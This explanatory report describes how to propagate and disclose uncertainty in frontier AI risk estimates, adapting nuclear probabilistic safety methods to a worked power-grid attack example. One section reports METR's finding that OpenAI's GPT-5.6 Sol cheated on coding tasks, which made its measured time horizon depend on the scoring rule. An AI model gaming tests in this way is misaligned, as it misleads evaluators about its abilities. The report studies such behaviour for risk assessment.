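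The biology trial offers a rare check on a forecast. Hong and colleagues report that the subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The researchers had assumed even higher rates when planning the trial, at 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. A rate of 27 per cent implies about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. The forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 did better, falling just inside the modelled interval for the sequence. Some errors went the other way, as novices did much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected, even without AI. This is a reason to widen ranges on both sides rather than lower every forecast. Because these are central forecasts, they show that the forecasters were wrong, but judging whether they were overconfident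 would require knowing how many of their ranges missed.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On their view, a risk model that multiplied outbreak risk by the laboratory ratio would therefore overstate the effect. After they saw the completed trial's results and each other's forecasts, the range of their biological risk estimates narrowed notably. Some of that narrowing may be a proper response to evidence, but some may be conformity, because seeing other people's numbers tends to pull estimates together whether or not the numbers are right. Analysts can guard against this by reporting the spread before and after discussion.

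An expert's range can also depend on what they see first. In SaferAI's test with altered figures, one reviewer was shown an estimate of 85 per cent with a range 35 points wide, and corrected it to 60 per cent with a range 40 points wide. The range had been 70 points wide before the alteration. One answer from one reviewer proves little, but it is a reason to collect an expert's own range before showing them anyone else's.

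The spread among simulated experts is poor evidence of how much anyone knows, because it depends partly on settings that the analyst chose. SaferAI told the language model that it had "historically" been overconfident, and set it to vary its answers so that five invented personalities would disagree. The simulated estimates still varied less than those of the human experts. For some inputs, the simulated experts gave a lower uplift for a harder benchmark task, even though the prompt stated that the AI system could do that task and all the easier ones.

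### From input ranges to a range for the result

Analysts usually propagate the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer draws one value at random from each input's distribution and calculates the result. After thousands of runs, the results form a distribution with a mean and percentiles. Drouin and colleagues check whether there are enough runs with the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.03, a hundred runs leave an error of 0.003 in the mean, which is too large when the threshold is 0.01. Ten thousand runs reduce it to 0.0003. This error measures only the precision of the simulation, so adding runs does not reduce the uncertainty in the inputs.

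Each input needs a distribution that suits it. SaferAI fits beta distributions to probabilities because a beta distribution only covers values between 0 and 1. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, it uses the PERT distribution, which is defined by a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. The analyst uses the expert's best guess as m, since studies suggest that people tend to report the most likely value, and then adjusts a and b until the distribution gives the expert's range the probability the expert stated.

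In the power-grid example, the analyst could replace the fixed 0.5 attempts a year with a PERT distribution from 0.1 to 1.7 with a most likely value of 0.3. Its mean is (0.1 + 1.2 + 1.7)/6, or 0.5, so the mean of the result would stay the same and its range would widen. Multiplying by the most likely value instead would give an answer 40 per cent lower. A drawback of using a PERT distribution for damage estimates is that it gives no probability to values above its maximum, where the worst disasters may lie.

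The simulation needs separate loops for chance and ignorance. Suppose each run draws the attackers' chances of success, then simulates one year in which they may black out the grid. More than 98 per cent of runs have no blackout, so the 95th percentile is zero successful attacks. This is correct as a prediction for one year, but it hides how poorly the analyst knows the underlying rate. In a two-loop simulation, the outer loop draws the uncertain parameters, and the inner loop holds them fixed while it simulates many years. Each pass of the outer loop gives one rate. Further testing could narrow the spread of those rates, but not the variation from year to year.

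SaferAI runs only one loop, which draws the inputs and calculates the expected annual loss directly, without simulating individual years. The resulting range represents uncertainty about the average loss, so it can support a claim such as 90 per cent confidence that expected annual damage exceeds a billion dollars. It can't give the probability that damage in a given year will exceed some amount, although Murray and colleagues give that as an example of what their method can do. They list the two-loop version as an extension they left out for simplicity. They also accept that the method probably understates the total where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and recommend modelling those events separately.

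Murray and colleagues ran their nine cyber models at two levels of AI ability: the best benchmark scores of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Total risk was significantly higher at the second level. More attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and greater damage all contributed, and none dominated across the scenarios. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the human experts' answers produced a distribution of total risk so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. The simulated experts' distribution was much less skewed.

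Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The ranges are still useful for deciding what to study next. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but the difference still suggests that better data on attackers and losses would narrow the totals more than another round of questions about individual steps.

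### Inputs that rest on the same evidence

A simulation that draws every input separately leaves out the state-of-knowledge correlation between inputs estimated from the same data. An appendix to the guidance by Drouin and colleagues illustrates this with two valves in parallel, a system that fails only if both valves fail to open. The valves are of the same type and their failure probability, X, is estimated from the same records, so the chance that both fail is X².

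The analyst needs the mean of X². The variance of X is defined as the mean of (X − E(X))², where E stands for the mean. Multiplying out the square gives E(X²) − 2E(X)E(X) + E(X)², which simplifies to E(X²) − E(X)². Rearranging gives

E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X.

An analyst who treats the valves as two separate unknowns multiplies the two means and gets E(X)², which is too low by the variance of X. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Its mean is 0.2, so multiplying the means gives 0.04. But the probability that both valves fail is 0.16 if X is 0.4 and 0 if X is 0, which averages to 0.08.

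Drouin and colleagues use figures from a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan, with a mean failure probability of 0.0015 and a mean square of 0.000006. The system fails on average six times in a million demands if the two failures share one unknown probability, but 2.3 times if their probabilities are treated as separate unknowns. Ignoring the link therefore understates the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance by a factor of about 50, which makes the standard deviation about seven times too small and the reported range far too narrow. The error grows with the spread of the shared input and with the number of events that depend on it.

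In large models, analysts save time by discarding combinations of failures whose frequency is below a cut-off. If they ignore the correlation when calculating those frequencies, they may discard combinations that belong in the total. An AI risk analyst who drops attack scenarios because their estimated risk looks negligible could make the same mistake.

A simulation can account for the correlation between inputs based on the same data by drawing one value in each run and using it for all of them. Drouin and colleagues note that this is often easier than working out beforehand whether the correlation matters. They expect rigorous assessments to do it, and accept a simpler treatment in rougher ones only if the correlation is unimportant.

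The estimates for all three steps of the power-grid example rest on the same three failed practice tasks. If each step has its own independent unknown chance of success, the mean stays at 0.004 attacks a year. If all three steps share one unknown chance, X, the calculation uses the mean of X³, which for Beta(1,4) is (1 × 2 × 3)/(5 × 6 × 7), or about 0.0286. Half of that is 0.0143 attacks a year, which is above the threshold of 0.01 even though no input has changed.

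| What the analyst assumes about the chances of success | Mean attacks a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A separate unknown for each step | 0.0040 | 0.0076 |
| One unknown behind two steps, another behind the third | 0.0067 | 0.0139 |
| One unknown behind all three steps | 0.0143 | 0.0314 |
| One unknown behind all three, after thirty more tasks with six successes | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |

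The second row shows that the crossing depends on how much the steps have in common. Getting into a network and shutting down control equipment call for different skills, and an analyst with separate tests of each could defend a figure between 0.004 and 0.0143. This analyst has no separate tests, so the third row best reflects what the analyst knows. The last row shows the effect of more testing. If thirty more tasks with six successes left the mean chance at 0.2, the mean risk would still fall by more than half, because the analyst would be less uncertain about that chance.

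In the third row, the median is 0.002 attacks a year, the 95th percentile is 0.073, and 28 per cent of the probability lies above the threshold. Whether the developer should compare its threshold with the mean or with a high percentile is a separate decision. With Beta(0.5,0.5) as the starting distribution, one shared unknown gives 0.0078 attacks a year, which is below the threshold, so whether a developer passes could depend on a choice that looks like a technicality.

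A shared unknown raises the estimate when attackers must succeed at every step, and lowers it when any one of several routes is enough. Suppose there are two routes, each with a Beta(1,4) chance of working. Attackers have a mean chance of 36 per cent of getting in by at least one route if the unknowns are separate, but 33 per cent if the routes share one unknown, because when one route is unlikely to work, so is the other. If a model mixes the two structures, an analyst can't tell by inspection whether the correction will raise or lower the estimate, and has to run the simulation.

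SaferAI's method captures the part of the correlation that comes from some experts being more pessimistic than others, because each run picks one expert at random and takes every input from that person. Suppose one expert puts each of the three steps at 0.1 and another puts each at 0.3. Sampling one expert per run gives an average of 0.014 for the whole attack, while drawing each step from a randomly chosen expert gives 0.008. The method misses correlation within one expert's answers, because it draws each of that expert's inputs independently. For example, an expert who doubts that benchmark scores carry over to real attacks should have the same doubt about every step.

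The number of attempts may also be linked to the chance of success. Murray and colleagues note that more attackers would probably try if their odds were better, and that their method does not measure this link. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. In the power-grid example, a positive covariance would raise the mean above 0.0143.

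## Model uncertainty and the assumptions that can change the answer

The estimate of 0.0143 successful attacks a year accounts for the power-grid analyst's uncertainty about how likely each step is to succeed, but it assumes that attackers have only one way through each step and one try at it. Suppose there is a second way into the power company's network, perhaps through a contractor's account, with the same unknown chance of success, X. If the two routes succeed or fail independently given X, attackers who can try both get in with a chance of 1 − (1 − X)², or 2X − X². The chance of completing all three steps then rises from X³ to X² × (2X − X²), or 2X³ − X⁴. For Beta(1,4), the mean of X³ is 1/35 and the mean of X⁴ is 1/70, so the new chance averages 3/70. At 0.5 attempts a year, that gives about 0.021 successful attacks a year, 50% more than before.

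More practice tasks would narrow the distribution of X but wouldn't show whether the contractor's account exists. The table gives the mean number of successful attacks a year under three structures, on the present evidence and after thirty more practice tasks with six successes.

| What the analyst assumes about attackers | Three failed tasks | After thirty more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One route and one try at every step | 0.0143 | 0.0054 |
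| A second route through one step | 0.0214 | 0.0094 |
| A second try at all three steps | 0.0500 | 0.0285 |

After the extra testing, the result is below the developer's threshold of 0.01 if attackers have one route into the network and try each step once. Adding a second route leaves the result just below the threshold, but allowing a second try at every step raises it to almost three times the threshold. The assumption that attackers try only once is therefore a key assumption, meaning a modelling choice whose reasonable alternatives could move the result across the threshold. The assumption that there is only one route is not a key assumption, at least on its own.

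### From a list of choices to a short list

Stage E of the nuclear procedure lets analysts find key assumptions without rebuilding the whole model for every doubt. The analyst first lists each choice in the model that has a defensible alternative. Drouin and colleagues suggest using the requirements of the industry's PRA standard as a checklist. AI risk analysts have no such standard, so they have to go through the risk model part by part.

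The analyst then drops the choices that do not affect the decision. If a plant owner wants permission to keep a backup generator out of service for longer, only accidents that begin with a loss of outside power matter, unless the decision also depends on the plant's total risk. Similarly, a company deciding whether to let its own staff use a model before release can set aside its assumptions about how the public gets around the safeguards, unless its threshold applies to the model's total risk.

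The analyst then describes each remaining choice in the columns of the uncertainty register. The description includes whether the choice affects one number, several numbers, the structure of the model, or a mixture, because the later tests differ for each. Changes that the analyst makes to the model for the decision need to be described in the same way. For example, a plant owner who wants to relax the maintenance rules for some parts has to model how that affects their reliability, and no accepted model exists. An AI company that lowers its risk estimate because of a new safeguard has to assume how often the safeguard will stop a determined attacker.

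A cautious assumption in one part of a risk estimate can hide a problem in another. El-Shanawany's *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* gives an example in which reactor operators must inject nitrogen to keep a reactor shut down. The usual cautious assumption gives them three hours and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Spreading probability over longer times, up to a day, lowers their average chance of failure to 0.65 in 1,000. The largest contributor to the risk is then a valve with a 0.9 in 1,000 chance of failure, instead of the operators. An owner who kept the cautious figure would have spent money on training when the valve mattered more. The probabilities are invented, but any similar numbers would change the ranking in the same way. An AI company that assumes the worst about one attack route could likewise misdirect its safeguards.

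Nuclear analysts often skip much of this work. Sparre and Authén (2019), in *Challenges in Risk Informed Decision Making*, describe the usual practice as logging uncertainties across the plant's documents without ranking them, then choosing which alternatives to run by engineering judgement "at best". They blame lack of time, budget and routine more than lack of method. Staff at Sweden's Forsmark plant do better by keeping a database of every source of uncertainty, which records its type, its treatment, the direction and size of its likely effect, and whether the treatment follows a consensus approach. They screen out the minor entries, rank the rest, and run alternatives for those at the top. They review the entries again when they use the risk model for a new decision, because an uncertainty that hardly affects total risk can matter a lot for a narrower question. For example, assuming that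 batteries never start the standby pumps usually makes little difference to total risk, but gives unrealistic results when analysts ask how much each power source matters.

### Testing whether an assumption is key

Drouin and colleagues offer a quick test for choices that affect a single event. The analyst sets the event's probability to 1, recalculates the risk, and divides it by the original risk. This ratio is an importance measure called risk achievement worth (RAW). The analyst then compares it with the largest acceptable ratio, which is the threshold divided by the original risk. In their example, a plant has a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year and a limit of 5 in 100,000, so the largest acceptable ratio is 5/3, or about 1.7. If an event has a RAW below 1.7, the plant stays within its limit even if that event always happens, so no assumption about that event alone can be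 key.

A RAW above the limit shows only that the assumption might be key. The analyst then works out the probability at which the result would cross the threshold and asks whether any credible alternative assumption would give that probability. In the power-grid example after the extra testing, the limit is 0.01/0.0054, or 1.85. If attackers always got into the network, there would be 0.022 successful attacks a year, a RAW of 4.1, so the step fails the quick test. The result would reach 0.01 if the chance of getting in were 45 per cent, up from its present mean of 20 per cent. The analyst can then ask experts whether a real company's network could be that much easier to enter than the practice one.

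PRA software usually calculates RAW from mean values without the state-of-knowledge correlation, and Drouin and colleagues warn analysts to understand the effect. In the example, leaving out the correlation lowers the original risk from 0.0054 to 0.004. An assumption that could at most double the risk would then seem harmless because it would raise the risk to no more than 0.008, but the correct maximum is 0.0108.

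The RAW values of several events can't be added together. If one assumption affects a group of events, the analyst has to set them all to 1 at once and run the model again. This doesn't help with the assumption that practice tasks are as hard as real steps, because it covers all three steps and setting them to 1 makes every attempt succeed. The analyst has to test credible alternatives instead. A choice of structure has no single probability to set, so the analyst usually rebuilds the affected part of the model. Rebuilding is unnecessary when the disputed branch comes late in a sequence that is already rare. If serious attempts on the grid happened less than once a century, no assumption about the later steps could raise the result above 0.01.

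Drouin and colleagues consider an alternative credible if it has a sound technical basis. Analysts often multiply an input by 2, 5 or 10, which Drouin and colleagues accept only if there is a reason for the factor. In the AI case, a gap between two testing teams' results for the same system would be a reason to raise its estimated chance of success by a similar amount. Without such a reason, doubling an input shows how sensitive the calculation is, but not whether the risk could plausibly exceed the threshold.

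Assumptions also interact. After the extra testing, assuming a second route into the power company's network gives 0.0094 attacks a year, and so does assuming a second route to the control systems. Neither assumption crosses the threshold alone, but together they give 0.016, which does. Drouin and colleagues have analysts group assumptions that affect the same function or accident sequence and test them jointly, because the combined effect may exceed the sum of the separate ones. In their example, a plant has lost power. How long its batteries last depends on how quickly operators switch off equipment, and restarting the generators depends on the batteries. An analyst who changed one assumption at a time would miss both interactions.

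If the estimate is over the threshold before any alternative is tested, as it is on the present evidence in the grid example, Drouin and colleagues treat every assumption that would push it further over as key. Otherwise, an analyst whose estimate was already over the threshold could report that no assumption changed the verdict.

### A scoring rule as a key assumption

Risk models for AI often take measured ability as an input, and that measurement can itself depend on a key assumption. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon" for each model it tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the AI system completes half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the system can run without help.

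In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same test setup. The test has more than a hundred coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and they take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts a run in which the model breaks the rules as a failure. R&D World reports the results of three ways of scoring the same runs:

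| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. METR's standard rule gives 11.3 hours, which is below the entire interval for the 71-hour estimate, 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval assumes that discarding the runs is right, so it leaves out the uncertainty about that choice. A reader who saw only the 71-hour estimate and its interval could not tell that METR's usual method gives a lower figure than the whole range. The statistical uncertainty is also large. By discarding the runs, METR lost data on several of the longest tasks, which probably explains much of the interval's width.

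Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures what the system achieved within the rules, and probably understates its ability, because a system that takes a shortcut might have been able to finish the task without it. Counting cheating as success credits the system for fooling a scoring program, a skill that would be of little use in attacking a power grid. Discarding the runs assumes that the system would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. An analyst who uses the time horizon as an input should run the risk model with both 11.3 and 270 hours. If the results fall on different sides of the threshold, the scoring rule is a key assumption and should be stated beside the headline figure.

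Less conspicuous choices also change the measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. Strictly, this was an error rather than model uncertainty, because there was a right answer. But the same post says that METR's method has many reasonable variations, and it fits alternative models to estimate their effect where possible. In a comment on the LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who does some work for METR describes building a Bayesian version of the time-horizon model that differs from both METR's and the post's. In January, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors complained in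 METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

A 20 per cent correction can matter when a result is close, but it is small compared with a factor of 24, so an analyst with limited time should run the scoring rules first.

### When an analyst can skip the alternatives

Analysts usually treat model uncertainty by running alternatives. Drouin and colleagues allow them to skip this wherever the assessment uses a consensus model, which they define generally as one that has a publicly available, peer-reviewed published basis and that "an appropriate stakeholder group" has widely adopted. Widely accepted PRA practices can also count. For a regulatory decision, the NRC must have used or accepted the approach for that specific kind of application, because a model's limitations may matter in one use but not in another.

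The guidance's examples of consensus models include the Poisson model, which treats events as arriving at random at a constant average rate, and two methods for estimating how often a common cause disables several parts at once. An analyst may use either method, but only because the two should give similar results. If they don't, they no longer count as consensus models and the analyst has to examine the difference. Parameter uncertainty remains even with a consensus model, because analysts may agree that pump failures follow a Poisson model without knowing the rate. Even the nuclear industry has no agreed list of consensus models, although the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, compiled a list of candidates in 2006.

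Some general statistical methods qualify for frontier AI. Bayesian analysis is on the nuclear list of examples, and is just as sound for counts of practice tasks if the analyst shows the effect of the starting distribution. The Poisson model is more doubtful because attackers, unlike pumps, learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker's first hundred failed attempts shape the next one, so a model that treats attempts as unrelated will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. In cybersecurity, the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' tactics is widely adopted, but it is a vocabulary for describing attacks and gives no probabilities. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

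The AI-specific parts of the calculation have nothing close to a consensus model. METR's time horizon has a published method and a wide audience, but defensible ways of scoring the same runs give results that differ by more than a factor of 20, which would disqualify it under the nuclear definition. No published method for converting a test score into a real attacker's chance of success is widely adopted. Analysts therefore can't use the consensus-model exemption for the choices that matter most. A company that calls its approach "industry standard" would need to show that other defensible approaches give similar answers.

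### Rival structures for AI risk

Researchers have also not agreed on the overall form of the model. Krystal Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for cyber risk. SaferAI's scenario-based method follows a particular kind of attacker through a chain of steps. The other method, which Jackson and others proposed, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes. The network represents the general conditions that determine whether a threat crosses a given risk threshold, including the strength of the defences. People who worked on each proposal wrote the comparison together, so it is unlikely to be hostile to either.

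The difference between a network and a chain of steps matters most when several steps have a common cause. In the grid example, a network could include the attackers' skill as a variable that influences all three steps. A chain can account for this shared skill only through conditional probabilities, such as those SaferAI asks its experts for. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the steps are independent and that this is rarely justified, since a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

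Networks also have drawbacks. For a variable with ten yes-or-no causes, someone has to estimate probabilities for 1,024 combinations of those causes. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Both methods get harder to use as parameters are added, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be linked and ten parameters have forty-five. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the links explicitly can add more uncertainty than it removes. They found no agreement on which form of model suits which AI risk, and if two groups model the same scenario in different forms, their results are hard to compare. At a minimum, the groups need to report the same quantity, such as successful attacks a year, and try each other's inputs.

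Modellers must also choose whether to represent an AI system's help as a higher probability of success or as a lower cost. Most of the calculations so far estimate how much more likely an attacker is to succeed at a step. A cost-based model would estimate how many tries the attacker can afford. Suppose each try at a step works 20 per cent of the time and a group has money for three tries, which gives it a 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, chance of success. An AI system that halves the cost of a try lets the group make six, and raises its chance to 74 per cent. A trial that measured success on a single try would find no uplift, because each try still works 20 per cent of the time.

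The cost-based figure assumes that the tries are independent. If the group lacks some essential skill, three more tries achieve nothing, and if defenders notice the early failures, later tries may be less likely to work. SaferAI's method captures some of the effect of extra tries because it estimates the number of attempts as well as probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues report that in some of SaferAI's cyberattack models the uplift comes mainly from more frequent attacks. But an analyst who records only the chance of success per try has assumed that money and time don't limit attackers. That assumption belongs in the register as model uncertainty, and the second-try row of the first table shows how much it can matter.

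### Whether to average the rivals

The remaining way to treat model uncertainty is to weight the rival models and combine them. Drouin and colleagues name two notable examples. One is the NRC's 1990 study, NUREG-1150, and the other is the approach to earthquake hazard that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee proposed in 1997, which uses structured expert judgement to weight competing models. Drouin and colleagues' own procedure doesn't require weighting.

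The argument for averaging models is that choosing one gives it a weight of 100 per cent, and people are rarely that confident in a single model. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among the experts at their workshop that the field will need several models, and suggest that combining them may be "the most principled and defensible path forward". They point to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it predicts best, given past results. Weather forecasters have used it to produce reliable ranges that are narrower than those from the raw collection of models. Averaging also helps decision-makers who need a single distribution to compare with a threshold.

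The weather comparison is weaker than it looks, because forecasters can check their models against records of what happened. AI risk analysts have no such records, so their weights would have to come from judgement. Earthquake specialists also rely on judgement, but they can check it against records of past earthquakes.

In the grid example, the verdict can depend on the weights. After the extra testing, the two main candidate estimates are 0.0054 attacks a year if attackers try once and 0.0285 if they try twice at every step. Their weighted average reaches 0.01 when the second has a weight of 20 per cent. An analyst who thinks second tries are 15 per cent likely would report a pass, and one who thinks they are 25 per cent likely would report a failure. The practice tasks contain no evidence on how likely second tries are, so the analyst would have to guess.

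Agreement between models can also be misleading. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions give similar results, which is reasonable if the models are independent. But two AI risk models with different structures could agree because of faults in a benchmark they both use for inputs. Jackson and colleagues' safer suggestion is that models that disagree about the total damage may still agree on which safeguard reduces it most. This helps a company choose between safeguards, but not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

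Averaging is easiest to defend when the list of rival models is nearly complete and there is evidence for the weights. AI risk models rarely meet either condition, and no set of weights accounts for the chance that every model on the list is wrong. An analyst who averages should publish each model's result next to the combined figure, along with the weight at which the verdict changes. In the grid example, the two models give 0.0054 and 0.0285, and the verdict changes at a weight of 20 per cent. A reader who knows something about how attackers behave can then form a view without repeating the calculation.

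## Completeness uncertainty and how to disclose what the model leaves out

Every estimate so far for the power-grid example assumes that attackers break into the power company's network from outside. The uncertainty register also lists attackers who bribe an employee, but the model gives that route no probability. The analyst knows about this omission and can work out how much it matters. Other routes may be missing because nobody has thought of them, so their effect can't be calculated. Bensi and colleagues call these two kinds of omission "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". An analyst can give a reason for a known omission or estimate its effect, but for unknown ones can only describe the search for missing routes and say what would limit the harm if the search missed something.

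### Screening a known omission

Drouin and colleagues give a plant owner three choices when the PRA lacks something a decision depends on. The owner can extend the model, narrow the proposal until the gap no longer matters, or show that the missing item is too small to affect the decision. For example, an owner whose PRA doesn't cover fires can change only equipment that plays no part in dealing with a fire. Similarly, an AI company with no estimate of the harm its model could do as an autonomous agent could release it without tools for operating other computers.

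Screening means showing that an item is too small to matter. Analysts usually begin with qualitative screening, which needs no calculation of risk. They can drop avalanches for a plant in the middle of a desert, for example. They can also drop a hazard that would neither force a shutdown nor damage the equipment needed in an accident, or one that another part of the assessment already covers. According to Drouin and colleagues, an analyst can't drop a scenario without a calculation because operators would probably recover from it, or because the plant meets its design rules. Even if the plant meets those rules, a hazard may still cause core damage too often to ignore. The argument for dropping a hazard must also hold separately for each way of running the plant, such as full power and shutdown.

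The same rules make sense for AI. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are already public, an analyst can leave out theft of the weights. But an analyst can't justify leaving out a type of misuse by arguing that staff would probably notice and close the account, or that the company followed its own safety framework. A reason for leaving out a risk may hold for the public product but fail inside the company if staff use a version without filters. When NRC staff review a qualitative argument for leaving something out, they ask whether it demonstrates that the item cannot affect the decision.

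If no such argument is available, the analyst has to quantify the missing item. A bounding analysis assumes the worst credible frequency and severity. A conservative analysis gives a higher figure than a best estimate would, but not necessarily the worst credible one. A realistic but limited analysis uses best estimates, with only enough detail to determine whether the item matters. The analyst can start with a bounding analysis and refine it only if it doesn't show that the item is negligible.

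In the grid example, suppose pooled records from comparable power companies cover 1,500 years of operation and contain no case of a bribed employee helping a serious attack. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.002 cases a year. The table compares three analyses with the model's own estimate after the extra testing, which is 0.0054 successful attacks a year.

| Analysis | Assumptions about bribed employees | Successful attacks a year | Share of the model's estimate |
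|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding | 0.002 cases a year, all successful | 0.002 | 37% |
| Conservative | 0.002 cases a year; the employee opens the network, and attackers have an even chance at each of the other two steps | 0.0005 | 9% |
| Realistic | One case in 1,500 years; the employee opens the network, and attackers have a 4.4% chance of completing the other two steps | 0.00003 | 0.5% |

The bounding figure of 0.002 is a fifth of the developer's threshold of 0.01, so it doesn't justify dropping the route. Drouin and colleagues let analysts drop an accident sequence if it contributes less than 1 per cent of the mean risk from its type of hazard, provided that everything they drop together contributes less than 5 per cent. The cumulative limit takes precedence because it stops analysts from splitting a large item into small ones. Without it, the grid analyst could divide the 0.002 among forty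 kinds of employee, at 0.00005 each, and drop them one by one.

Only the realistic analysis puts the route below 1 per cent, and it would probably not pass a review. NRC staff check that a bounding analysis uses the worst credible frequency and outcome, and that the effect is negligible even then. The grid analyst's frequency is questionable because the records predate the AI system, which might help attackers find and persuade an employee. The frequency is also a 95 per cent limit, and Drouin and colleagues leave decision-makers to judge whether such a high percentile is bounding or only conservative.

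When reviewing a conservative analysis, the staff look for credible outcomes worse than any the analyst considered, and check that the frequency covers the whole group of events. In one example in the guidance, an analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches is not bounding, because a smaller or larger break could be worse. The grid analyst assumed that the employee only lets attackers into the network, but someone in the control room might be able to shut down the equipment directly. The frequency should also include employees who help because of blackmail or a grudge.

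For a realistic analysis, the staff check that the models and data are as detailed as the screening limit requires. If one bribed employee in ten could complete all three steps for the attackers, the realistic figure would rise from 0.00003 to 0.00009 successful attacks a year. That is 1.7 per cent of the model's estimate, which is over the limit.

The route therefore has to stay in the estimate. If the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling the missing item, the owner must model it to that standard or narrow the proposal. Otherwise, the owner can submit the conservative or bounding estimate. AI risk has no endorsed standards, so the grid analyst can add 0.002 for bribed employees and label it as a bound. This brings the total to 0.0074, still below the threshold. But if attackers had a second outside route into the network, the same addition would raise the model's result from 0.0094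 to 0.0114, above the threshold. Counting bribed employees therefore makes the assumption of a single outside route a key assumption, which it was not before.

A screening argument can also stop being valid when conditions change. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a plant that screens out tornadoes because barriers protect it from flying debris, then temporarily moves a barrier. Similarly, a company that dropped a scenario because its model couldn't browse the web has to reconsider that scenario when it gives the model browsing.

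### Leak terms

Even a careful list of routes will be incomplete. Analysts can allow for this with a leak term, which is a probability that the outcome happens through some path the model doesn't include. If the modelled paths give a chance p of success per attempt, and the leak is an independent chance l, the total chance is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − l).

In the grid example, the estimate after the extra testing is 0.0054 successful attacks a year from 0.5 attempts, so p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.0108. A leak of 1 per cent raises p to 0.0207 and the result to just over 0.01 successful attacks a year. The result reaches the threshold at a leak of about 0.9 per cent. If the same 1 per cent is only an extra way into the network, attackers still have to complete the other two steps, and the result rises only from 0.0054 to 0.0056.

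Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero throughout SaferAI's method "for the sake of simplicity". In two footnotes, they acknowledge that the term is important and do not claim to have included every path to success. Zero is a reasonable choice for a first version, but as an estimate it means certainty that attackers have no other way to succeed. The paper's abstract, however, contains claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". A company that uses the method to make such a claim should state next to it that the leak was set to zero.

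Past incidents can give a rough estimate of how much the model leaves out. If an analyst sets aside fifty successful attacks that were not used to build the model, and four of them fit none of its paths, the model covers about 92 per cent of past successes. Dividing by 0.92 raises the model's estimate from 0.0054 to about 0.0059. This correction only covers paths attackers have already used.

The choice of scenarios has the same weakness. Murray and colleagues say that their selection "had a bias toward more historically common scenarios", although they included a few novel features for variety. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. The bias matters more for AI than for a risk like burglary, because a new model can make an unprecedented attack practical.

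Murray and colleagues suggest that anyone who sets a threshold with their method should work out how each modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents. If a scenario accounts for a tenth of its category's risk, for example, it would get a tenth of the category's share of the threshold. Analysts would have to estimate that fraction with little evidence, as they would for a leak.

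Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of it. A lower bound can still help a company find the most dangerous pathway or compare safeguards. It can also show that a risk is above a threshold, but not that it is below one.

### Disclosing the search for unknown omissions

A company can't list what nobody has thought of, but it can publish enough about its search for a reader to judge how much it may have missed. The starting point is the scope of the estimate and a list of exclusions with a reason for each. Drouin and colleagues mention several reasons why analysts leave things out: they believe the contribution is negligible, they lack the resources, or nobody has developed a method. A reader should worry much more about an exclusion for lack of a method than about one with a calculation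 behind it. Entries for the grid example might look like this:

| Omitted item | Reason | Evidence | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribed employee | Bounded at 0.002 a year and added to the total | 1,500 years of records with no case | After any known case, or any test in which the AI system helps to recruit staff |
| Attackers steal the AI system and remove its safeguards | Covered by a separate estimate | That estimate and its date | After any change in security |
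| AI agent starts an attack that no person intended | No agreed method | None | After any such incident in testing or use |
| Attacks on several power companies at once | No time before release | None | Before the next release |

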